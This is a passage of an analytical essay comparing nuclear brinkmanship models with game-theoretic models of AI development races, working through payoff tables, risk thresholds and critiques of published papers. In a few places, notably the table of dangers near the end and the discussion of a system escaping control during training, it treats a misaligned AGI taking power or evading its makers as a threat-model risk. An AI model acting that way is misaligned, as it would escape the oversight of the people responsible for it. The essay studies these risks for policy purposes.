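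The framework is sensible, but it gives one example of each kind of crisis, and placing those examples takes a good deal of judgement. Bell and Macdonald treat a large gap between arsenals as one sign that somebody may gain by striking first. The United States had many more nuclear weapons than the Soviet Union in 1962, so Cuba counts as brinkmanship only if American leaders saw no real advantage in using them. Bell and Macdonald classify Kargil as a staircase crisis, while Schram treats it as a case that Powell's trade-off explains. The same crisis can't be good evidence both for a model in which leaders control each step and for one in which they respond to the risk of losing control.

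Later crises in South Asia also offer little support for the brinkmanship models. The Nautilus Institute's *A Quarter Century of Nuclear South Asia* examined five episodes, including the 2001–02 standoff and the 2008 Mumbai crisis, and concluded that Pakistan's signals did not follow the Cold War pattern. Many were meant to reassure other governments or end the crisis, and were closer to ordinary diplomacy than to threats.

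Evidence from nuclear crises supports some parts of the models better than others. The trade-off between using more force and raising the risk of nuclear war is well documented. Kennedy chose the blockade of Cuba over an air strike partly because of it, and India's restraint at Kargil is hard to explain without it. The more precise claims, such as how much force a challenger will use for a given balance of resolve, have hardly been tested. No crisis has ended in nuclear war, so nobody can check how fast the danger rises with force, and participants in the Cuban crisis gave widely different estimates of the danger.

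## Races in which danger is a side effect of speed

A developer that hurries in an AI race improves its chance of winning and adds to the danger, much like a challenger that brings more force in Powell's model of limited war. Unlike the challenger, the developer gains nothing from letting a rival see the danger.

### Skipping precautions to finish first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) is an early model of such races, and many later ones build on it. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Each team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e, and a disaster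 at 0, where e measures enmity between teams. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad for a team as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, neither knows its own capability or its rival's, and each capability is equally likely to take any value from 0 to μ. When μ is large, the teams' capabilities usually differ so much that skipping tests rarely decides the race. If a team lowers its safety level s by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by 0.01/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth es. But in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, the same cut makes disaster 1 percentage point more likely. The two effects balance at s = μ/(2e). With μ and e both equal to 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, and half of all races end in disaster.

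Teams that know more usually take more risk. The table shows the chance of disaster for two teams with e = 1, calculated from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas.

| Range of capability (μ) | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own capability | Each knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |

A team that knows only its own capability cuts corners when it is weak, so the winner is dangerous only if every team is weak. When teams know each other's capabilities, the leader cuts corners whenever the runner-up is close, which happens more often than every team being weak. With e = 0.5 and a capability gap of 0.2, the leader can keep its safety level at 0.4. To draw level, the runner-up would have to cut its own to 0.2. Winning would then be worth 0.2 to it, the same as letting the leader win (half of 0.4), so it has no reason to catch up.

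Lower enmity can reverse the ranking of the last two columns. With μ = 1 and e = 0.5, the chance of disaster is 56 percent if each team knows only its own capability and 42 percent if each knows both teams' capabilities.

The teams choose their safety levels at the same time, so no team can use its carelessness to put pressure on another. If a rival did find out, the carelessness would give it a stronger reason to win, whereas in chicken a reckless opponent gives a driver a reason to swerve. With e = 0.5, losing to a team whose safety level is 0.9 is worth 0.45, and losing to one whose level is 0.4 is worth only 0.2.

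### How much a small lead is worth

In that model, the highest score always wins, however small the lead. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck. Two states again trade safety for performance, but a lead only makes winning more likely. How much more likely depends on m, the decisiveness of the race. A state that drops every precaution improves its performance by 1. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52 percent chance of winning when m is 1, 62 percent when m is 5, and 88 percent when m is 20.

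More decisive races are usually more dangerous because cutting corners on safety gains a state more. Decisiveness also determines whether it is safer for rivals to know each other's capabilities. In one example with high enmity, this knowledge makes the race more dangerous when decisiveness (m) is above about 6 and less dangerous when it is below. States that discover they are far apart in capability compete less, however decisive the race is, while those that discover they are close cut safety drastically, but only if a small lead is likely to decide the race.

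Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate decisiveness with the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons. Nobody could tell how much extra effort would speed up the work, and physicists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the Americans could forecast fairly accurately how long the work would take, and spending rose steeply. In 1945 they went ahead with the first test, although the physicist Edward Teller had feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. This sequence fits the model, but the war also spread during those years, and growing fear of Germany would explain the change just as well.

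The missile race of the 1950s is a weaker example. In 1957 Khrushchev claimed that Soviet factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", and the American air force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. Emery-Xu and colleagues attribute the American build-up to this mistake, since a state that thinks it is behind takes more risks. But by 1961 the Americans knew that they had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviets' 4, and most of the build-up, to more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, came after that. The number of missiles is also a poor guide to the chance of an accident, which is what the model describes.

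In a further version, the loser's tests can also cause a disaster. Suppose the danger depends equally on both states' precautions, enmity is 0.9 and neither state knows its own or its rival's capability. Each state then chooses a safety level 45 percent lower than if only the winner's precautions counted, unless it would have chosen full safety in that case. Safety falls because a state's own precautions now remove only half of the danger it faces if it wins, and if it loses, they mostly benefit a rival whose success it hardly values.

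States in these models choose once. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) ask when states will deploy a technology before they have learned how to limit its risks. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the state behind is not very capable, that state holds back unless it catches up. If they are very hostile and the gap is smaller, the state behind deploys a risky version, and the danger to both falls if it catches up. A close race can therefore be safer, whereas in the one-shot models the most dangerous rivals are close and know each other's capabilities.

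They also find that making the riskiest versions of a technology safer can add to the danger, because states become more willing to use them. In a simple example with W = 1, L = 1 and C = 10, a careful version of a technology wins 50 percent of the time and causes a disaster 2 percent of the time, while a fast version wins 70 percent of the time. If the fast version carries an 8 percent risk of disaster, the careful one is the better choice, with an average payoff of −0.18 against −0.32. If research cuts the fast version's risk to 6 percent, its payoff rises to −0.14, so the state switches to it and the risk of disaster triples from 2 to 6 percent. The danger falls below its original level only if further research cuts the fast version's risk below 2 percent.

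In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager describe a bargain that can sometimes lower the risk without anyone enforcing it. The state that is behind agrees not to pursue one kind of technology, and the leader shares other discoveries in return.

### Rivals who all release the technology

In the standard race models, one winner deploys the technology and the others drop out. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) instead models rivals who each develop a version and use it against each other. Each player decides how tightly to restrict its own version. Looser restrictions make it stronger in the contest but bring it closer to an unknown threshold beyond which it destroys everyone. The loosest restrictions any player chooses determine the danger to everyone.

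A player who is stricter than the loosest rival should therefore loosen its restrictions to match. This improves its chance of winning and adds no danger, because the rival's restrictions already determine the danger. Unless players choose at random, they all end up with the same restrictions, and only the player who values winning most determines how strict these can be. A second player as reckless as the first never adds danger, unlike the second set of lamps in the mine example.

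Suppose two equal rivals have the usual values, and the danger rises in proportion to how loose the restrictions are. Polborn uses α for how much strength decides the contest. If a player loosens its restrictions by 1 percent, its chance of winning rises by α/4 percentage points and the danger rises by 1 percent of its current level. In the safest equilibrium, these effects balance, and the chance of disaster is α/(α + 20).

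| α | Chance that a technology 10% stronger wins | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 5% |
| 4 | 59% | 17% |
| 20 | 87% | 50% |

In the last row, each rival loses 5 on average, although it would lose only 1 by conceding. A leader with these values would concede in a nuclear crisis once the risk passed 18 percent. But a player who conceded in this race would still face the rival's technology, which is just as dangerous as before. A worse equilibrium also always exists, in which every player drops all restrictions because the others have.

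Polborn finds that disaster is most likely with two rivals, provided that players value winning less than they fear disaster. With α = 20 and the values above, the chance of disaster falls from 50 percent with two players to 41 percent with five and 28 percent with ten, because each extra rival makes it less likely that a slight loosening will decide the contest. Armstrong and colleagues find the reverse in most cases. With μ = 1 and e = 1, moving from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from 50 to 80 percent if no team knows its own or its rivals' capabilities. I would not rely on Polborn's result to judge how the number of AI companies affects the danger, because it assumes that every version of the technology becomes dangerous at the same threshold. If each company's system could go wrong in its own way, every additional company would add a new source of danger.

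Polborn's main historical case is the wartime worry that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, one of the leaders of the American bomb project, first thought it better to accept "the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. He then said he would stop if the chance was more than about three in a million. The calculated figure was slightly lower, and the project continued. Polborn considers such precision a fantasy, since the real question was whether the physicists had chosen the right model. In the formula for critical risk, Compton's limit implies a C of roughly 670,000 when W and L are 1.

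The danger put no pressure on Germany because the Americans worked in secret. Hitler heard about a similar danger from his own side. According to his armaments minister, Albert Speer, the physicist Werner Heisenberg could not promise that a chain reaction would stop, and Hitler was not pleased.

### A disaster that costs everyone the same

The model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) is bleaker, because the size of the disaster has no effect on when competitors deploy.

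Two states race to deploy AGI, and each chooses when to do so. Longer safety research makes deployment safer, with diminishing returns. The first to deploy is the leader, the other is the follower, and the game then ends. Let V be the value of the prize, I the investment the leader has to make, π the chance that deployment is safe, and S the follower's share of the prize. As before, C is the cost of disaster to each side, which Tan writes as D. The average payoffs are:

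- Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)C − I
- Follower: SπV − (1 − π)C

The term (1 − π)C appears in both lines because a disaster strikes the follower as hard as the leader.

Tan derives two thresholds for the prize. At the *preemption threshold*, I/((1 − 2S)π), leading and following are worth the same. The term (1 − π)C drops out of this comparison, which Tan calls the "cancellation effect", so the threshold does not contain C. At the *survival threshold*, (I + (1 − π)C)/((1 − S)π), leading is worth zero. This threshold rises with C.

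Suppose the follower gets nothing, the investment is 1, deployment is safe with probability 0.8, and a disaster causes a loss of 20. The preemption threshold is then 1/0.8 = 1.25, and the survival threshold is (1 + 0.2 × 20)/0.8 = 6.25.

| Prize | Payoff from leading | Payoff from following |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4.2 | −4 |
| 1.25 | −4 | −4 |
| 4 | −1.8 | −4 |
| 6.25 | 0 | −4 |
| 8 | 1.4 | −4 |

At a prize of 4, a state expects to lose 1.8 if it deploys first and 4 if its rival does, so it deploys. Tan calls the range of prizes between the two thresholds the "suicide region". If the loss from a disaster is 40 instead of 20, the expected losses at a prize of 4 rise to 5.8 and 8. Deploying first is still better by 2.2, and the region now stretches from 1.25 to 11.25. Tan concludes that a worse disaster makes the region larger without deterring anyone, and that even a serious accident would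 do little to slow the race.

A planner who cared about both states would count the disaster twice and wait for a prize of 11.25 in the original example. Even this figure is too low if the disaster also harms people outside the two states, whom the model leaves out.

Tan suggests either sharing the prize or requiring collateral. If the follower is guaranteed 44 percent of the prize, the preemption threshold rises to 11.25, the same as the planner's. Under the second remedy, a developer posts collateral and forfeits it if it deploys without a safety certificate. Tan calculates that the collateral has to be twice the loss from a disaster, or 40 here, and admits that nobody could post such a sum for a global catastrophe. But his formula assumes that the developer loses the collateral only in the 20 percent of cases where deployment goes wrong, while under the rule he describes, any developer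 that deploys without a certificate loses it. If forfeiture is certain, collateral of 8 is enough.

### Believing oneself the safer developer

The cost of disaster, C, cancels out only if the danger is the same whoever deploys. Tan also considers a developer who thinks its own system is safer than its rival's. For that developer, leading is worth an extra C times the difference between the two systems' chances of safe deployment. Tan calls this extra value the "saviour premium".

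Suppose a developer puts its own chance of safe deployment at 80 percent and its rival's at 75 percent. With C = 20, the premium is 0.05 × 20 = 1, which covers the investment. The preemption threshold therefore falls to zero, and the developer would deploy first even with no prize. With C = 40, it would do so even at a further loss. When developers trust their own safety more than their rivals', those most afraid of a disaster have the strongest motive to hurry.

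Tan attributes this reasoning to Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, who founded xAI. They cannot all be the safest, but the reasoning requires only that each developer believe it is. Tan does not discuss the reverse case, in which a developer thinks its rival is safer. A developer who puts its own chance of a safe outcome at 75 percent and its rival's at 80 should wait unless the prize is at least about 2.7, and a larger C would raise that threshold. An honest comparison of safety standards could therefore slow the less careful developer, if that developer believed the result.

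### The comparison with nuclear deterrence

Tan contrasts his result with a nuclear standoff, in which the prospect of a worse war makes both sides more cautious. He cites Powell's 1988 paper and 1990 book, but he models the decision to strike first and destroy the rival's weapons before it can retaliate. Waiting is worth zero in this version, because the threat of retaliation preserves the peace. With the same numbers as before, a first strike is worthwhile only if the prize is above 6.25, and this threshold rises with C.

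In Powell's models, no state launches an all-out attack, and each side decides only how much risk of an unintended war to run before it backs down. A larger C lowers critical risk because a state that backs down escapes the danger, but states in Tan's nuclear example don't have that choice.

The first-strike threshold and the survival threshold in the AI race are both 6.25, and they come from the same formula because the follower's share is zero. The two cases differ only in the value Tan assigns to waiting, which is 0 in the nuclear case and −4 in the AI race. But a government that expected its rival to strike that night would also be unsafe if it waited. The contrast between AI and nuclear weapons therefore depends on what each side expects the other to do.

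### If both sides could wait

Tan compares leading only with following, which means that somebody always deploys. Suppose instead that both states can go on waiting, at a payoff of zero. If both deploy at once, assume that a coin toss decides who leads, for an average payoff of −2.9. At a prize of 4, the game looks like this:

| | Rival waits | Rival deploys |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0, 0 | −4, −1.8 |
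| Deploy | −1.8, −4 | −2.9, −2.9 |

This is a stag hunt. Waiting is better than deploying if the rival waits (0 against −1.8), but deploying is better if the rival deploys (−2.9 against −4). The game therefore has two equilibria, one in which both wait and one in which both deploy.

Tan's thresholds turn out to mark the borders between different games:

| Game | Prize, if C = 20 | Prize, if C = 40 |
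|---|---|---|
| Harmony: waiting is best whatever the rival does | Below 1.25 | Below 1.25 |
| Stag hunt: waiting is best if the rival waits | 1.25 to 6.25 | 1.25 to 11.25 |
| Prisoner's dilemma: deploying is best, but both would prefer to wait | 6.25 to 11.25 | 11.25 to 21.25 |
| Both prefer deploying to waiting | Above 11.25 | Above 21.25 |

The suicide region is the range of prizes for which the game is a stag hunt. When the loss from disaster, C, doubles, the region expands to include prizes that previously produced a prisoner's dilemma. At a prize of 8, mutual restraint is impossible if the loss is 20 but possible if it is 40. Tan takes this growth as a sign that catastrophe fails to deter, but if both sides can wait, it means that restraint can hold over a wider range of prizes.

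The size of the disaster, C, also matters to a state that is unsure whether its rival will deploy. With a prize of 4 and C = 20, waiting is better as long as the chance that the rival deploys is below 62 percent. With C = 40, that limit rises to 84 percent. C stops affecting the choice only if the state is certain that its rival will deploy.

Tan discusses a 2025 RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which mutual restraint becomes stable once the harm from misalignment (an AI system pursuing goals its makers did not intend) exceeds the advantage of moving first. He replies that their model describes the period before a race begins, while in his the opponent's acceleration is "the default rather than a strategic choice". That may be true at present, but it is an assumption. His evidence is that OpenAI disbanded a safety team in 2024 and that the United States and China sped up while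 researchers were warning of catastrophe. This shows that developers are in a hurry, but not that they would deploy a dangerous system if they expected their rivals to wait. Anthropic's decision to postpone pre-training its next model is weak evidence on the other side, since it concerns training rather than deployment and the delay is only six weeks.

Tan's account of safety research gives another reason to wait. He assumes that safety improves with time but compares leader and follower at a single moment, so the gain from extra research does not affect the choice between leading and following. By his formula, if some amount of research makes deployment 80 percent safe, twice as much makes it 96 percent safe. With a prize of 4 and C = 20, a state that deployed at 96 percent safety would expect to gain about 2, and its rival would expect to lose 0.8. Ignoring any losses from delay, the loser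 of that later race would do better than the winner of a race run today, who expects to lose 1.8.

A state's knowledge of its rival's progress then becomes very important. Tan agrees that a leader can safely ignore the race while monitoring confirms that its rival is far from being able to deploy. He expects this to change once a state that is behind sees that the other is nearly ready, because it may then deploy an unsafe system rather than lose everything. Emery-Xu and colleagues similarly found that decisive races are most dangerous when the rivals know they are close. Monitoring would therefore become less reassuring as a race nears its end, when a premature deployment could do the most harm.

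## What happens to the danger when one side backs down

In the simplest nuclear models, a concession ends the danger. In Tan's model of the AI race, a side that lets its rival deploy first faces the same chance of disaster as if it had deployed first itself. The models differ in how much danger remains after one side backs down, and a single model can represent both cases if it lets that amount vary.

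### One model for crises and races

The following model is an illustration and does not come from the literature. Two sides each choose between racing and holding back, which in a nuclear crisis mean standing firm and conceding. If neither races, nothing changes and both get zero. If only one races, a disaster happens with probability p₁, which is the remaining risk. If there is no disaster, the racer gains W and the other side loses L. If both race, a disaster happens with probability p₂, and if there is none, each side has an even chance of winning. Each side loses C in a disaster.

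The table shows one side's average payoffs when W and L are equal.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 0 | −(1 − p₁)L − p₁C |
| Race | (1 − p₁)W − p₁C | −p₂C |

Racing against a rival who holds back pays when p₁ is below W/(W + C). With the usual values that is 1/11, or about 9 percent. Racing against a rival who also races pays when

(p₂ − p₁) × C < (1 − p₁) × L.

The left side is the danger the second racer adds, multiplied by the loss from a disaster. The right side is the loss from conceding, which a racer suffers only if its rival does not cause a disaster first.

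In a nuclear crisis, p₁ is close to zero. The second condition then becomes p₂ × C < L, so the full harm of disaster affects the choice, and a side should give way once the chance of war passes 10 percent. At the other extreme, conceding doesn't change the danger, so p₁ equals p₂ and the left side of the condition is zero. Racing is then the better response to a racing rival, however large C is, which Tan calls the cancellation effect. C still matters to a side whose rival is holding back.

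The harm from a disaster, C, affects the choice to race unless the second racer adds no danger. Suppose one racer creates a 12 percent risk of disaster and a second adds 3 percentage points. A side whose rival is racing should then hold back if a disaster would be more than about 29 times as bad as losing. If the second racer adds only 1 point, the threshold rises to 88 times. Someone who regards human extinction as hundreds of times worse than losing a race would hold back in both cases.

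The 10 percent limit in the nuclear case is lower than the 18 percent critical risk for the same W, L and C. Critical risk is based on the assumption that the rival will certainly give way if no disaster happens first, so standing firm can improve a side's position from −1 to 1. In the model here, neither side gives way and each wins half the time, so standing firm improves the position only from −1 to 0. The 9 percent limit for racing alone is lower still because a side whose rival is holding back has no loss to avoid and can only improve its position from 0 to 1.

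### Four combinations of risk

The next table uses W = 1, L = 1 and C = 10. The payoff when both hold back is zero in every row.

| Risk if one races (p₁) | Risk if both race (p₂) | Race alone | Both race | Hold back while rival races | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 0.45 | −1 | −1.45 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 5% | 20% | 0.45 | −2 | −1.45 | Chicken |
| 12% | 15% | −0.32 | −1.5 | −2.08 | Stag hunt |
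| 12% | 30% | −0.32 | −3 | −2.08 | Harmony (both hold back) |

Convincing a rival that the other side will race can make it give way only in chicken. If the risk is 5 percent when one side races and 20 percent when both do, a rival who expects the other side to race loses 1.45 on average by holding back and 2 by racing, so it holds back. If the risk when both race is 10 percent instead, the rival loses only 1 by racing, so it races too. In the stag hunt, a rival who had been holding back would start to race once convinced. In harmony, the rival holds back whatever it believes.

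Pressure through risk therefore works only if a second racer adds a lot of danger. With these values, the second racer has to add about 9 percentage points. The danger of racing alone also has to stay below about 9 percent, because above that the side making the threat would not want to race even if its rival gave way. In the chicken example, a threat that works still leaves both sides with a 5 percent chance of disaster, compared with none in a model of Cuba where p₁ is zero.

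A developer cannot create this pressure just by being careless. Skipping safety tests adds danger whether or not the rival races, so p₁ and p₂ rise together. If carelessness raises the risks from 5 and 10 percent to 12 and 17 percent, the second racer still adds only 5 percentage points, and the rival still does better to race. The careless developer would also have a negative payoff even if the rival stopped. To frighten a rival into stopping, a developer would need a danger that exists only while the rival keeps racing.

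### Where the second racer's danger comes from

Suppose that each developer's system can cause a disaster independently of the other's. If each carries a 5 percent risk, p₂ is 9.75 percent, close to the first row of the table. The rival's risk then doesn't affect whether to race against it. Racing is the better choice if the risk from one's *own* system is below L/C, or 10 percent, whether the rival's risk is 5 percent or 50. A more dangerous rival makes disaster more likely whatever one does, so it shrinks the difference between racing and holding back but never reverses it.

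If both developers' systems carry the same independent risk, the game is a prisoner's dilemma when that risk is below 9 percent, a stag hunt between 9 and 10 percent, and harmony above 10 percent. The game can be chicken only if losing matters much less than winning. With L = 0.2, for example, it is chicken when each system's risk is between about 6 and 9 percent. Even then, a developer can't frighten its rival by being more reckless, because the rival's choice depends on the risk from the rival's own system.

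If only the winner's system can cause a disaster, as Armstrong and colleagues assumed, a reckless rival is a reason to hurry, as with Tan's saviour premium. For a developer whose own system has a 5 percent risk, racing is better than holding back by 0.95 when a racing rival's system also has a 5 percent risk, and by 1.4 when the rival's has a 15 percent risk. The gap is larger with the riskier rival because racing offers an even chance of replacing a dangerous system with a safer one.

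When the danger comes from the two sides interacting, a second racer adds much more than its own share. In the Cuban missile crisis, Soviet submarines were dangerous because American destroyers were hunting them, and a concession separated the two. The nearest equivalent in an AI race is the haste that competition causes. Suppose a developer with no close rival tests carefully and runs a 5 percent risk, while two developers chasing each other cut their testing until each runs a risk of about 10.6 percent. The combined risk, p₂, is then 20 percent, and the game is chicken. Backing down makes everyone safer only if the winner uses its lead to be careful.

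### Which game do published models describe?

The usual case for racing treats the race as a prisoner's dilemma. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* reportedly influenced American policy circles, wrote that any arms control agreement would be extremely unstable because breaking out would be too easy and tempting. Others have since argued that the race is a stag hunt, in which an agreement could hold. Much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about p₁ and p₂, which the writers rarely state in those terms.

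*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that neglects safety. Exactly one country develops AGI and receives a payoff of A, while the other receives B. If only one country accelerates, the slower one gets there first with probability x, which is below one half. If one or both accelerate, each country's payoff falls by the same amount, c. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c, and a stag hunt if it is smaller.

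For example, let A be 10, B be 2 and x be 25 percent, so the dividing line is c = 2. The last column shows what happens if a second accelerating country adds to the danger, which their model does not allow.

| | c = 1 | c = 3 | c = 1 for one, 4 for two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep to the baseline | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Accelerate alone | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| Both accelerate | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Keep to the baseline while the rival accelerates | 3 | 1 | 3 |
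| Game | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Chicken |

In the first two columns, a country always does better to accelerate if its rival does, because c is the same whether one country accelerates or both do. Abraham and colleagues call chicken "generally unrealistic" for AGI in their appendix. Their formulas produce chicken only if c is negative, which would mean that accelerating makes the world safer. They also mention a case in which coming second is better than coming first, but that game is still a prisoner's dilemma. The third column shows that chicken can arise without a negative c if two accelerating countries are more dangerous than one. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge among their model's limitations that this would change the game.

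Abraham and colleagues also consider a race in which AGI may arrive in any round and ordinary AI earns money until then. If each country commits to one pace until AGI arrives, mutual restraint can be stable even with c = 1, as long as the baseline pace earns enough. If AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in each round, the baseline has to earn about 0.11 more per round than accelerating alone. It has to earn 1 more at 50 percent and 4 more at 80 percent. Restraint is therefore harder to sustain when AGI is likely to arrive sooner. They keep the chance of arrival constant and leave a rising one to future work.

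Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, is more pessimistic about repetition. He starts with a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China in which cooperation would give the most economic growth, but mutual sabotage is the equilibrium. Repeating the game, adding "wonder weapons" that depend on AGI, and allowing preemptive strikes all make the competition worse. The two countries might cooperate to stop the technology spreading, under some conditions, only when he adds existential and systemic risks that accumulate over time. This last result agrees with the model here, in which a higher p₁ makes mutual restraint stable. The model here includes only racing and holding back, not sabotage, so the two models are hard to compare on that point.

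*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), a post by a philosophy teacher, also concludes that the race is a stag hunt. The author assumes that the first superintelligent AI can defeat or prevent any later one, so only the winner's system matters and p₁ equals p₂. The author also assumes that winning is as good as losing is bad. The game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt when the chance of doom exceeds W/(W + C), which is also the limit for racing alone in the model here.

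This limit does not contain L, so fear of losing cannot turn the stag hunt back into a prisoner's dilemma, but it does affect how much the sides need to trust each other. If p₁ and p₂ are both 12 percent, a side should hold back if it thinks its rival is less than 27 percent likely to race. If losing is twice as bad, that figure falls to 20 percent. So a country that dreads losing can want the same agreement as its rival but insist on much better inspections.

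The author notes that Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have each put the chance of doom at 10 percent or more, and concludes that on these estimates cooperation with China should be possible. But these may be the wrong figures to use, because they presumably describe the race as it is going, which is closer to p₂, the danger when both sides race. Whether a side would break an agreement depends on p₁, the danger if it raced while its rival kept to the agreement. Someone who puts p₂ at 10 percent and p₁ at 5 is in a prisoner's dilemma, and could share Amodei's view of the danger while agreeing with Aschenbrenner about the treaty.

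The limit also depends on whose gains and losses count. One commenter on the post points out that a leader who expects advanced AI to spare him from aging has much more to win than the model assumes. If W were 5 instead of 1, he would race alone at any risk below 33 percent. An essay in TIME similarly argued that whether Meta beats Microsoft may not matter much to most people but might matter a great deal to researchers and investors chasing fame and fortune. A developer who weighs a disaster only three times as heavily as a win would accept a risk of up to 25 percent.

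The assumption in the post most worth questioning is that only the winner's system matters. In reply to another comment, the author agrees that if a losing side's misaligned AI could also cause doom, holding back could be the only equilibrium throughout the upper range of risks. With independent risks and the usual values, holding back becomes the only equilibrium once each system's risk passes 10 percent.

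### The case against racing, step by step

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, start from a prisoner's dilemma and change its payoffs one argument at a time. They ask readers to consider only the order of the payoffs, not the exact numbers. The table shows one side's payoffs at each step.

| | Starting point | After counting the risks of a race | After doubting that the winner will dominate | After adding the benefits of cooperation |
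|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Race alone | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Hold back while the rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The payoffs in the final column form a stag hunt. At the second step they lower the payoff only when both sides race, as if a lone racer created no extra danger. But they concede that most of the risks are already present when only one's adversary is racing. If so, the payoffs in the second and fourth rows should fall too. Lowering the second row helps their argument because racing alone becomes less tempting, but lowering the fourth hurts it because holding back while a rival races becomes worse.

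If danger is added only when both sides race, as in the table, a catastrophe bad enough to push the third row below zero would make the second column a game of chicken and the last column a harmony game. The paper notes in a footnote that human extinction may be much worse than a rival's dominance, which would justify such a change, but it does not follow this up.

Their doubts about dominance have a clearer effect. They argue that the winner may need a very large lead to dominate its rivals, and that rivals can shrink that lead by stealing the winner's model or sabotaging its data centres. They report that AI companies are generally thought to be at level two or three on a five-level security scale, where only level five can stop the best-resourced state attackers. If a lead is worth less, both W and L shrink. In the first row of the four combinations, with risks of 5 and 10 percent, halving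 them is just enough to turn a prisoner's dilemma into harmony. Doubling C has the same effect, because only the ratios of W and L to C matter.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a side should do if its rival is certain to race. They consider such certainty unrealistic, partly because a side that holds back makes its rival less likely to race. This is true in a stag hunt, but in a prisoner's dilemma the rival races anyway, and in chicken holding back gives the rival a reason to race. They are therefore assuming that the AI race is a stag hunt, which is what they are trying to show. Their better argument is that racing may convince a rival that mutual restraint is impossible even when it is not.

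They also say that no race to AGI had begun when they were writing. Governments were investing little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between countries, and developers were publishing many leading models for anyone to use. CNAS (2026) describes a similar picture in China a year later. AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing, but it is not the guiding goal of the Chinese AI community as it is in Silicon Valley, and it may never be. If China is not racing, the United States has no reason to hurry for fear of coming second, and its choice of whether to race alone depends only on W, C and p₁.

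Katzke and Futerman (2025) start from an assumption made by people who favour racing, that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. They argue that, if so, a race for it would raise the risks of war between great powers, of losing control of AI, and of weakening liberal democracy. They conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, another name for a stag hunt. But a more powerful technology raises both the prize and the harm from a disaster, and if both double, the 9 percent limit does not change. Their conclusion holds only if the danger grows faster than the prize. That is plausible for states that put survival first, but less so for a government that regards defeat as equivalent to destruction.

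### Which dangers remain

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five ways in which advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, and add that the race would make nuclear war more likely. They do not consider what would happen to each danger if one side stopped racing, so the right-hand column gives a rough judgement.

| Danger | If one side stops |
|---|---|
| A misaligned AGI takes power | Falls if the remaining developer spends its lead on safety, and otherwise stays |
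| Someone uses an AGI to seize power | Fewer groups have the chance, but the winner meets less resistance |
| A state starts a war to stop its rival's AGI | Falls if the side that stopped accepts its position, and rises if it does not |
| Disruptions pile up until societies break down | Falls if change slows |
| People hand over control to AI systems bit by bit | Continues where companies in the same country still compete |
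| AI weakens nuclear deterrence | Continues as the winner's weapons and intelligence improve |

The first row matters most for p₁, and there are good reasons to think a lead would help. Much safety research aims to find out whether a system is dangerous, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that such research is far less useful to a developer who can't risk stopping. They add that if a race doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study the systems at each level of ability. A developer whose only rival has backed down could stop, and could also spend longer studying its systems at each level. But it wouldn't have to do either, and it might fear that its rival would start again.

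The case for backing down is weaker when the danger is nuclear war. A state that gives up the race may see its rival approach a technology that could make the state's own nuclear weapons useless. AI might, for example, help the winner find its missiles and submarines. Khrushchev, by contrast, kept the rest of his nuclear arsenal after withdrawing the missiles from Cuba. A state that fears losing its weapons is more likely to misread an ambiguous signal as an attack. If backing down increases the danger of war by enough, p₁ could even be higher than p₂, and the second condition would then favour racing more strongly as C grew.

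### Building and firing

Hunter Ash, whom the 2026 post quotes at length, rejects comparisons with nuclear weapons altogether. A country can build nuclear weapons without using them, he writes, but with AGI "making it and 'firing' it are the same action". A country that agrees not to build AGI therefore has nothing to retaliate with if its rival breaks the agreement in secret. Ash concludes that restraint makes sense only if the chance of doom is well above 50 percent.

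His first claim is true of a system that escapes its makers' control while they are still training or testing it. It is less convincing for a system that stays under control, because the developer decides separately whether to train it, use it internally and release it. Tan's model treats deployment as a separate decision, which a developer can postpone to do more safety research. If Ash is right, though, inspectors would have to watch training as well as use, a much harder task.

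His second claim, that the side that held back cannot retaliate, fairly describes most race models, including the one here. Nuclear deterrence fails without retaliation, because the danger to an attacker comes from its victim's weapons. But a developer in an AI race is in danger from its own system, so if p₁ is high enough, it will not want to race alone even against a rival that cannot retaliate.

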